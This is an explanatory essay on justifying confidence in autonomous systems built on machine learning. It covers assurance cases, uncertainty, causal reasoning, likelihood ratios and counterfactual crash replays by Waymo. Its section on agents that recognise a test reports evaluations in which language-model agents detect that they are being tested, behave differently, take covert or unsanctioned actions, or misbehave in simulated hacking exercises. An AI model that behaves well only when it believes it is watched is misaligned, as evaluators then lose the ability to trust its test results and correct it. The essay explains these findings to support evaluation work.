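# Counterfactual arguments and mathematical assurance for autonomous systems built on machine learning

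## Why confidence in a learned system is hard to justify

Assurance, in engineering, means grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. Aviation regulators demand it before a new airliner carries passengers, and anyone who must decide whether a driverless car, a drone controller or a software agent may operate needs it too. The decision is hard because these systems contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. A driverless car uses them to find pedestrians in camera images, and often to plan its path. Engineers have good methods for justifying confidence in conventional safety-critical software, but these depend on reading the software and comparing it with a statement of what it should do. A learned component contains little that engineers can read, and very often there is no complete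 statement of what it should do.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured document in which engineers justify their confidence in a system by linking a top claim to evidence through explicit argument. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) describe its parts in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*. A claim is a statement about some property of the system. Evidence is whatever the case rests on, such as test results, formal analysis, or records of development and use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is a claim made without support.

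Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle bus. "The shuttle is safe" is too vague to test, so the assurance case starts with a precise claim: on this route, in daylight, at no more than 20 mph, the shuttle injures someone less than once in ten million miles. The case then splits that claim into smaller ones, such as that the shuttle detects pedestrians at 40 metres, that it can stop within 40 metres, and that it will not leave the route. Test-track measurements can settle the claim about stopping. But someone also has to argue that the smaller claims jointly cover the ways a shuttle can hurt people. A case with good braking data can still fail because nobody considered the doors closing on a passenger. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, advises assessors to look for evidence against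 the system too, and assessors who find none probably haven't looked hard enough.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers justify confidence in conventional software. They list the hazards, write requirements that remove or reduce each one, and turn the requirements into a specification. They then show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any code serving no requirement does no harm. This requires detailed knowledge of how the system works. Testing supports the argument but cannot replace it, because the tolerable failure rates are too low for any practical amount of testing to demonstrate.

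A failure rate is the probability of a failure per unit of use. For catastrophic failures of an airliner, the tolerable rate is about one in a billion flight hours. American roads see a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, which at an average of 30 mph is roughly three in ten million hours of driving, or about 300 times the airliner rate. Driverless cars may have to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be far too little. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers.

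### What goes missing when a component learns

A braking controller can be specified in equations, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent specification for "pedestrian". *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) points out that a pedestrian in an image is an emergent phenomenon that cannot be defined pixel by pixel. The paper uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Training data partly fills this gap. As Dstl observes, a hundred thousand labelled pictures amount to a partial requirement to treat similar things as pedestrians, though it is unclear whether that requirement covers a person in an inflatable costume.

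The problem remains. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it the specification bottleneck and notes that formal verification, testing and monitoring in operation all require an already specified property to check. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists perception components among the things existing specification languages fail to capture.

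Reading the design does not help much either. A trained network's design is its weights, millions or billions of numbers set by training, and an inspector could examine every one without learning whether the car will detect a cyclist at dusk. Researchers have had some success in linking particular concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby, in a 2025 revision of their report, judged this still some way short of what assurance needs. Conventional code inspection is also limited. When Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the code of YOLO, a popular open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible weights. These faults are worth fixing, but fixing them all would not show whether the network, with the right weights, detects people.

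A learned system's behavior also depends on its training data. If every cyclist in the training pictures wears a bright jacket, the network may come to rely on jackets to recognize cyclists. Training usually requires too many pictures to check by hand, so developers often have another AI system label them, and its mistakes go into the training set.

Finally, autonomous systems keep encountering situations that nobody anticipated. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included that. They add that new cases like this do not seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them.

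### Chance, ignorance and change

Developers can reduce the range of situations a system must handle by restricting its operating domain, the conditions (places, weather, traffic, speeds) for which they intend it. A car that drives itself only on motorways in dry daylight encounters far fewer unexpected situations than one that crosses a city at night. But developers must then also provide assurance that the car can detect when it is about to leave the domain, for instance as it enters a fog bank.

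Two kinds of uncertainty remain inside the domain. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world. Someone who knew exactly how often children run out from between parked cars still couldn't say whether one will on the next trip. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more evidence could reduce. A team with forty hours of driving in sleet can only roughly estimate how often its camera misses objects in those conditions, and four thousand more hours would make that estimate much more precise.

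*Addressing uncertainty* grades ignorance on a scale borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose a team reports that its camera misses 3% of objects in sleet. At the bottom of the scale is chance, which determines the objects the camera misses on a given day. Next is uncertainty about whether the true rate is 2% or 4%, which statistical confidence intervals can express. Above that, the evidence may be incomplete, perhaps because all the sleet fell in one city with one kind of street lighting. At the top, people do not know the structure of the situation. For example, road salt might freeze on the lens, and nobody has thought of it. Uncertainty of this kind can't be reliably quantified. A confidence interval can be very narrow however large the uncertainty is at the higher levels, and I think overlooking this is the most common mistake people make when they see a single impressive figure.

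Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people gathered the evidence and those in which the system operates. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving camera, using illustrative figures rather than measurements. The camera misses 3.8% of objects in sun, 7.3% in rain and about 10.4% in snow. If 60% of driving happens in sun, 30% in rain and 10% in snow, it misses 5.5% overall. If the same car moves to a place with 20% sun, 30% rain and 50% snow, the rate rises to 8.1%, even though the camera has not changed.

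Distribution shift can also affect a car that stays in the same area, because the environment changes over a deployed system's lifetime, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by estimating a component's performance separately for each situation and weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. This accounts for a change in how often each type of weather occurs, but it helps less with a situation that nobody thought to include.

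### Three kinds of causal question

The camera example also shows why the exact question one asks of the data matters. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means observing which things occur together. The camera misses 4.8% of objects in scenes that happen to be bright, compared with 5.5% overall, so brightness appears to help.

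Doing concerns what happens if someone intervenes. Were every scene bright, whatever the weather, the camera would miss 5.85%, which is worse than leaving things alone. The explanation is that bright scenes are mostly sunny ones (82.5% of them, against 60% of all scenes), and the camera does well in sun. Turning up the light does not bring the sun out. To get the effect of the intervention, one keeps the weather as it is and averages over it, writing "do" for the deliberate change:

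P(miss | do(bright)) = 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.105 × 0.1 = 0.0585

The first number in each product is the miss rate in bright light for sun, rain or snow, and the second is how common that weather is. Gansch and colleagues calculate that an engineer who trusted the 4.8% and added software to brighten the pictures would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting pictures towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

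This calculation uses only observed data, but it assumes that weather is the only thing affecting both brightness and misses. Pearl discusses a diagram of the same shape and notes that the data can neither confirm nor refute its assumptions. An experiment that set the brightness at random would not need the assumption about weather.

Imagining means reasoning about how one past case would have turned out under different conditions. For example, the camera missed a particular cyclist in rain and bright light, and we want to know whether it would have seen that cyclist in medium light. In rain, it misses 8% of objects in bright light and 7% in medium light, so out of 1,000 objects it would miss 80 in bright light and 70 in medium light. If the 70 are all among the 80, the camera would see only 10 of those 80 in medium light, or 12.5%. If the two groups do not overlap, it would see all 80. Both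 cases are consistent with the miss rates, so the chance that it would have seen this cyclist lies anywhere between 12.5% and 100%.

More test drives would make the 8% and the 7% more precise but would not narrow that range, because each moment on the road is observed at only one level of light. Narrowing it requires a model of the mechanism that specifies which objects fail under which conditions. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states the general rule that each step up Pearl's ladder needs stronger assumptions or data. People still ask counterfactual questions, the hardest kind, because they sometimes need to know about a single case. A court deciding whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action needs to know about that injury, not the average across many.

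### Where doubt enters the case

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, trace the gaps in assurance to the causes of uncertainty in the arguments. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives a more detailed breakdown. Uncertainty arises in the environment, because traffic is complex and people are unpredictable; in observation, because sensors have limited range and resolution; and in the technical system, because its internal models may be wrong. Assurance uncertainty is the additional doubt about whether the assurance case has correctly judged how much of the other uncertainty remains.

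That last doubt can concern the context the case assumes, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For the camera, the list of weather conditions may be incomplete, or the labels in the test set may be wrong. Doubt about the inference is the easiest to overlook. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system then switched between classifying her as vehicle, other, bicycle and unknown, and its tracking software never established a trajectory for her. Evidence that the car detects pedestrians would have been true here, but it would not have supported the claim that the car avoids them.

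Burton and colleagues recommend building causal models of the environment and the system, so that engineers can judge more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete and consistent. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose that such models take the form of a machine-checkable description of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. This seems a sensible way to open omissions to criticism, though a model will still leave out anything nobody has thought of, such as the frozen road salt. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain because of the complexity, and want developers to revisit the case repeatedly and be open about how strong it is.

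### Assuring the component or the system around it

People who work on assurance disagree about where to put the effort. Some try to justify confidence in the learned component itself, through careful training, testing and analysis. AMLAS, a widely cited guidance document from 2021, takes this approach. It goes through the stages of developing a machine-learning component and builds an assurance case from each.

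Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to design the system so that little depends on the learned component, an approach they call the dependability perspective. It treats the component as an untrusted black box and surrounds it with runtime monitors, which they call "guards". These are separate components that watch the system in operation and step in when it breaks a condition. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the choice as one between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem.

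Their best example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the network and turn the drone back. Neither system uses machine learning, so engineers can use established methods to assure the claim that the drone stays in its block, however badly the network flies.

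In city traffic, a monitor that checks a car's planned manoeuvres needs the positions of pedestrians, and usually only learned perception can provide them. If the perception system misses someone, the monitor can't account for them. Conventional emergency braking avoids this dependence but is crude. Tests by the American Automobile Association found current systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. The failure rates of two different perception systems can't simply be multiplied, because some scenes are hard for any system. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, both will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent.

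Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a layered design instead. Diverse learned systems handle nearly everything, so a simple, conventionally assured backup rarely has to act. Because the safety claim rests on the backup, modest confidence in the learned parts is enough. This is a good design, but it needs a backup that covers the hazards, and for city driving nobody has shown one that does so without also braking for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that both perspectives are necessary and that a continuum runs between them. Under AMLAS, safety claims about a component are meaningful only within the wider system. The two camps therefore differ mainly over how much a safety case may rely on the learned component. The case for a geofenced drone can avoid relying on it at all, but the case for a city car has to rely on it to some extent, even if justifying that reliance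 is considered intractable. Software agents built on language models look harder still, since it is difficult even to define a correct result for much of what they do.

### Two families of method

Counterfactual arguments use a particular case, such as the log of a crash, a proposed change to it (another driver, another action, a defective system), and a model of what would have happened after that change. Mathematical methods use a precisely stated property and information relevant to it to produce a proof or a bound. That information can include miles driven and failures counted, beliefs held before testing, the weights of a network and the equations of the vehicle it controls, or a record of past prediction errors. Methods that use a record of past performance also require an assumption about how closely future conditions will resemble past ones.

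## Would the evidence look different if the system were unsafe?

Evidence supports a claim about a system only if the evidence would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose a developer claims that a drone's obstacle detector is sound, and the detector passes a test. If a defective detector would also have passed, an assessor learns nothing from the result, however demanding the test seems. Whether a defective detector would have passed is a counterfactual question, because it concerns a detector that may not exist. The same kind of question applies to every item of evidence in an assurance case.

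The likelihood ratio puts a number on the answer. Write C for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E | C) for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The ratio is

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Bayes' rule converts this ratio into a change of confidence. The prior is the probability someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Expressed as odds, meaning p / (1 − p), the rule is

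posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor starts with 0.5 confidence that a detector is sound, which is odds of 1. A sound detector passes the test 99% of the time. If a defective one would pass 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.60 = 1.65, and a pass raises the assessor's confidence to 1.65 / 2.65, or about 0.62. If a defective one would pass only 1% of the time, the ratio is 99 and a pass raises confidence to 0.99. A sound detector is equally likely to pass in both cases, and the certificate records the same result, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from how often a defective detector would pass.

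### How much a piece of evidence weighs

A high posterior does not show that the evidence was good, because the assessor may already have believed the claim. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) therefore weighs evidence with confirmation measures, which are formulas for how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. The table applies the measures it discusses to the two tests above, using base-10 logarithms.

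| Measure | Formula | Defective system passes 60% | Defective system passes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log [P(C∣E) / P(C)] | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| L-Keynes | log [P(E∣C) / P(E)] | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Eells | P(C∣E) − P(C) | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| L-Eells | P(E∣C) − P(E) | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Good | log [P(E∣C) / P(E∣not C)] | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | [P(E∣C) − P(E∣not C)] / [P(E∣C) + P(E∣not C)] | 0.25 | 0.98 |
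| Carnap | P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Shogenji | 1 − log P(C∣E) / log P(C) | 0.32 | 0.99 |

Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, dates from his codebreaking work with Turing in the Second World War. Carnap's measure is flawed because it depends on how probable the evidence was in itself, so irrelevant evidence can change the score. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that depend only on the prior and the posterior. They expect most measures to agree when evidence is strong, but still see value in using several, because each requires a different judgment from the assessor. By Bayes' rule, Keynes and L-Keynes must give the same number, so comparing them tests whether the assessor's judgments are consistent. For example, an assessor is being inconsistent if they say that a test raised confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, and also that sound systems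 pass it 99% of the time and systems in general 90%, a ratio of 1.1.

Good's measure is better than Keynes' at separating strong evidence from very strong evidence, which is usually what a safety decision needs. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) let experts answer in words and then assign numbers: 0.5 for neutral, 0.9 for confident and 0.99 for very confident. A move from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes' measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". But nobody who starts neutral can score above 0.30 on that measure, since even certainty only doubles a probability of 0.5. On Good's measure, the same move scores 0.95, and a move from neutral to very confident scores 2.00.

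Most of the benefit comes without any arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether each test result is correct. The developers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but someone asks whether the requirements have changed since then and finds that they have, slightly. An oracle that misjudges the new requirements would have done just as well on the old version, so the validation is no evidence that the oracle judges those requirements correctly.

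Evidence can also carry considerable weight and still leave a claim improbable. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease, gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, and 1% of the population is ill. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, yet the chance that the person is ill is only about 9%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people asked for this probability answer 85% on average. They suggest that people are judging the weight of the evidence instead of the probability.

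### Sensitive beliefs and safe beliefs

Philosophers arrived at a similar condition by asking how knowledge differs from a belief that happens to be true. Someone looks at a stopped clock that reads 8:14, and by luck it is 8:14. The belief is true, and clocks are normally good evidence, but the person does not know the time.

Robert Nozick explains this by arguing that knowledge must be sensitive to error, meaning that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. The belief based on the stopped clock fails this condition, because at 8:15 the clock would still have read 8:14 and the person would have believed it. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard require instead that the belief be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong, so it must be true in similar situations where the person forms it. This sense of "safe" is unrelated to whether a vehicle hurts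 anyone. The stopped-clock belief fails the safety condition too.

The two conditions differ when error is possible but very remote, even though they look like contrapositives of each other. Sosa's example is a bag of rubbish dropped down the chute of an apartment building. The resident believes that it will soon be in the basement. If it snagged on the way, the resident would still believe this, so the belief is not sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag, so the belief is safe, and most people would say the resident knows where the bag is going.

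In terms of probability, sensitivity roughly requires P(E | not C) to be low, and safety requires P(not C | E) to be low, which also depends on the prior. Suppose an assessor is already 99.9% sure that a detector is sound, and it then passes the weak test, which defective detectors pass 60% of the time. The chance of a defect is now about 0.06%, so the assessor's belief is safe, though the test contributed very little. The medical test has the opposite problem. Nine in ten healthy people test negative, so a belief based on a positive result is fairly sensitive, but about 91% of positive results are wrong.

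Engineers can't inspect a learned component as they can conventional software, so they have less reason to be confident that it is safe before testing it. It therefore matters more how likely the tests are to detect an unsafe component.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that people should trust a learned system only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and explains this using the safety condition. On the rival view, computational reliabilism, a high rate of correct outputs in actual use is enough. Vandenburgh replies that a high rate can be very easy to achieve. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, with little or no connection between its outputs and who is ill. Similarly, a court would not hold a bus company liable for a crash merely because it runs 80% of the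 city's buses.

The condition allows steps inside the model to use irrelevant features. Vandenburgh describes a toy model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 when z exceeds 0.5. The value of y can affect z but never changes the answer. The model also has to withstand only the attacks that are likely where people use it.

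Reliabilists can still ask what is lost if a model identifies gulls by the water behind them, when gulls are nearly always near water. Little would be lost if an assessor already knew how often the model failed in use. But someone deciding whether to deploy a system has to infer that rate from tests, and the inference fails if the model is then used somewhere gulls don't usually appear against water, such as a zoo.

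### What would a defective system have done?

For a mechanical part, engineers can often find P(E | not C) directly. For example, they can fit worn brake pads and see whether the car passes the braking test. For a learned component, "not C" covers every possible defect, and nobody has a complete list of defects to try. The probability that a defective system passes is an average over the kinds of defect, weighted by how common each one is.

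Suppose that nine in ten defective detectors have crude faults and pass a test 1% of the time, while the tenth has learned a misleading shortcut and passes 99% of the time, as often as a sound one. The average chance that a defective detector passes is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. A pass then raises an assessor's confidence that the detector is sound from 0.5 to 0.90. If every defective detector passed only 1% of the time, a pass would raise it to 0.99. Repeating the test can't raise confidence above 0.91, because detectors with the shortcut keep passing. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and for a real network someone would have to guess it.

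Shortcuts go undetected in testing when the test data resemble the training data. Vandenburgh discusses a model for detecting Covid in chest x-rays. Its images of healthy patients came from one collection and its images of Covid patients from another, and the model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the space above the patient's shoulders. It scored very well on test images from the same two sources. Any model that had learned only to tell the sources apart would have done the same, so the score was almost no evidence that the model could detect Covid. DeGrave and colleagues, whose 2021 study is the basis of the example, made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and found that performance dropped. A test like that gives much stronger evidence, because a model relying on the background would probably fail it, but someone has to suspect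 the background before they can design the test.

Evidence is also weaker when the developer chooses the test set. Suppose a camera misses every cyclist at night, and 2% of driving scenes in a city contain a cyclist at night. If an assessor draws 200 scenes at random, there is a 0.98^200, or 1.8%, chance that none of them contains a cyclist at night and the camera passes. If the developer picks 200 scenes from a library filmed by day, the defective camera passes as often as a sound one, and the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of about 57. Even an honest developer might choose such a test set, because the people who build an assurance case are trying to show that the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard confirmation bias as a natural hazard of that job.

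Their example of selected evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald noticed that the sample contained only planes that had survived. Many planes hit in the engine were missing because they had crashed, so the engine needed the extra armour. An assessor can likewise ask which scenes never reached a developer's test set, and why.

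### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike brakes and cameras, a software agent built on a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test. If an unsafe agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, P(E | not C) rises as the agent gets better at recognising tests.

Current models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. However, these models were asked to make the distinction, and an agent at work may never consider whether it is being tested.

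The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through simulated hacking exercises designed to reveal whether they would attack people outside the exercise. The researchers then searched the models' written reasoning for any suggestion that the exercise was a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 suggested this in 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said a test of alignment 45% of the time.

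The gap between those figures greatly affects how much an assessor can learn from a pass. An unsafe agent might always behave well when it recognises a test and otherwise pass 1% of the time. If it recognises 2% of tests, it passes about 3% of them, and a pass raises the assessor's probability that the agent is safe from 0.5 to 0.97. If it recognises 45%, it passes about 46%, and the same pass raises that probability only to 0.68. Mythos 5 often misbehaved in these exercises, so it does not fit this example, but an assessor of a better-behaved model would need to know which figure to use.

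This has already happened with later Anthropic models, which took fewer unsanctioned actions in the exercises, or none, but also identified the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently tell whether the improvement reflects better alignment or better recognition of tests.

It is uncertain how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. A higher rate in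 the tests is a warning that they look artificial. A low rate is weaker evidence that they look realistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the report notes.

Recognising a test can make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer. If it treats its surroundings as simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people. In the institute's exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, against 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. OpenAI found signs of such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

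## Replaying crashes with a different driver

Engineers can ask counterfactual questions about crashes as well as tests. Suppose a car turns left across oncoming traffic, an approaching car hits it, and someone dies. Would a better driver in the approaching car have stopped in time? To find out, engineers rebuild the crash on a computer and rerun it with a different driver in one of the cars. They call this counterfactual simulation.

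Replaying crashes is attractive because fatal crashes are so rare. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, cite estimates that a fleet would have to drive over 10 billion miles to show statistically that it prevents deaths. Their employer, the robotaxi company Waymo, drove 6.1 million miles in 2019, and at that pace 10 billion miles would take more than 1,600 years. A replay gives an answer in an afternoon, but the answer depends on several details that nobody recorded at the time, which engineers have to fill in.

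### How a replay works

Scanlon and colleagues replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a city where Waymo runs driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm first reconstructed each crash. It used police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the cars' data recorders to work out how the vehicles had moved before impact. The firm did not know that Waymo would use the results, or for what purpose, so it had no reason to favor a particular result.

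The next step is to replace one driver with Waymo's driving software, the Waymo Driver. Suppose the original driver approached a junction at 60 mph in a 40 mph zone and hit a turning car. If the software starts from the same point, 200 metres back, and keeps to 40 mph, it will reach the junction 3.7 seconds later, when the turning car has gone. It would get credit for avoiding the crash just because it arrived late. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two vehicles would still have collided if neither had reacted to the other. They also started the software far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, so that the software could settle into normal driving first.

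A replay must also specify how other road users behave. In the Chandler replays, the other driver follows a fixed path and never tries to avoid the collision, even if the real driver did. This usually makes the software look worse, because real drivers often brake or swerve at the last moment. The replays also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, because the records rarely show where it was. This can make the software look better, since swerving into the next lane is harmless in an empty simulation but might have hit someone on the real road.

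The simulation uses the same software as the taxis. Its simulated sensors have a limited range and field of view and take time to recognise things. The software can behave slightly differently from one run to the next, so Scanlon and colleagues ran each case five times and kept the worst result. Where they did not know exactly when a traffic light had turned amber, they tried the possible timings in half-second steps and again kept the worst result.

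If the vehicles still collide, the last step is to convert the impact into a risk of injury. For two cars, engineers calculate each car's delta-v (its change in velocity during the crash) and the direction of the force. Direction matters because a side impact is more dangerous than a frontal one with the same delta-v. Curves fitted to past crashes then give the probability of a serious injury, defined as at least 3 on a standard medical scale from 1 to 6.

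In four of the Chandler replays, the Waymo Driver still collided but at a lower speed:

| Crash | Impact speed, original driver | Impact speed, Waymo Driver | Serious-injury risk, original | Serious-injury risk, Waymo Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% | 37% |
| 2 | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% | 12% |
| 3 | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% | 13% |

One way to combine the crashes is to add up their risks, which gives 1.17 for the original drivers and 0.63 for the Waymo Driver, a reduction of 46%. All four crashes were fatal, yet the risk of serious injury in crash 3 is only 11% according to the curves. The curves cannot account for everything that affects survival, such as a victim's health before the crash, so they are more useful for comparing two drivers than for predicting whether a particular victim would have lived.

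### Waymo's software in human crashes

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Scanlon and colleagues obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. They replaced only drivers of passenger vehicles without trailers, on roads that Waymo had mapped with speed limits of 45 mph or less. That left 72 crashes. Some involved two eligible drivers, whom they replaced one at a time, so there were 91 roles to simulate.

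In 52 of these roles, the Waymo Driver replaced the initiator, the driver who made the first surprising move, whether or not that driver was legally at fault. It avoided all 52 crashes without braking or steering hard. But many of these tests were easy. The original driver had run a red light in 13 of the 52 cases and drifted out of lane or lost control in another ten. In 24 more, the driver had turned or driven across traffic without waiting for a safe gap. Almost any working self-driving system would stop at a red light and stay in its lane, even one with a serious defect elsewhere, so these results are weak evidence that the Waymo Driver has no such defect. They are better evidence that many fatal crashes come from mistakes this software rarely makes.

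The other 39 roles are more demanding because the Waymo Driver replaced the responder, who had to deal with someone else's surprising move. It avoided 32 of the crashes (82%), including all ten with pedestrians, and reduced the severity of four (10%). The remaining three (8%) were unchanged. In all three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, in one case while it was waiting at a red light, and there was little any driver could have done.

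In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, the Waymo Driver detected the problem early and slowed down gently. It needed no emergency manoeuvre, which Scanlon and colleagues define as braking harder than 0.5 g or steering very sharply. They suggest that the human drivers may have failed to do the same because they were distracted. They also suggest that the reconstructions may be inaccurate, in which case the real drivers may have had less time than the simulated one. Traffic missing from the simulation is another possible reason, since a van in the next lane could have blocked a human driver's view.

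### When a safety driver takes over

Waymo also uses replays to study crashes that a human prevented. During testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when something looks wrong. Counting only real crashes would make the software look safer than it is, because the safety driver may have prevented others. Engineers can take the log up to the takeover, let the software continue driving in simulation and see whether it hits anything.

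Including simulated contacts makes a large difference to the record. Waymo reported that its cars had 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects over 6.1 million miles in 2019, all with a low risk of injury. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 in simulation. The rate is about 3 contacts per million miles if only the real ones are counted, and nearly 8 if both are.

After the takeover, the log shows how other people reacted to the safety driver. If the safety driver braked and a cyclist then rode past in front, nobody knows what the cyclist would have done had the car kept going, so the engineers have to simulate a reaction. If their simulated cyclist is more alert than real ones, the replay will miss some collisions. If the cyclist never reacts, the replay will include collisions that would not have happened. In Chandler, an unresponsive driver was a reasonable worst case because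 a crash had really occurred, but that reason does not apply after a takeover, when there was no crash.

### An attentive human for comparison

Doing better than drivers who were in fatal crashes is a low standard. Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, according to the police. Someone deciding whether to allow a driverless car may want to know how it compares with a careful driver. To make that comparison, engineers use a reference driver, which is a computer model of what a careful person would have done in the same conflict.

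Waymo's first reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober person who is always looking at the danger, which makes it more consistent than any real driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Waymo Driver with NIEON in some of the Chandler crashes.

The hard part is deciding when the reference driver reacts. People respond sooner when a danger develops quickly, so a fixed reaction time, such as one second, does not work well. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left, and an approaching driver assumes it will keep waiting. The car then starts to creep forward, which is the first surprising sign that it may not wait. A moment later it is obvious that the car is going to cross. NIEON models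 this as a change in the driver's belief, from "it will wait" to "it will cross", as evidence builds up. People follow written rules to mark the start and end of that build-up for each kind of conflict. A statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes then predicts the response time from the time between the two marks.

Once NIEON responds, it brakes the way people do in emergencies. Its deceleration rises at 30 m/s² per second to 8.3 m/s², which takes a little under 0.3 seconds. It can also swerve left or right while braking, unless that would take it off the road or into something beside it.

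Small differences in response time can decide whether a car stops before it reaches a danger. At 40 mph, a car travels about 9 metres in half a second, and braking at 8.3 m/s² it needs about 19 metres to stop. If the danger is 35 metres away, a driver who responds after half a second stops with several metres to spare. A driver who responds after a full second reaches it at about 13 mph, even ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force.

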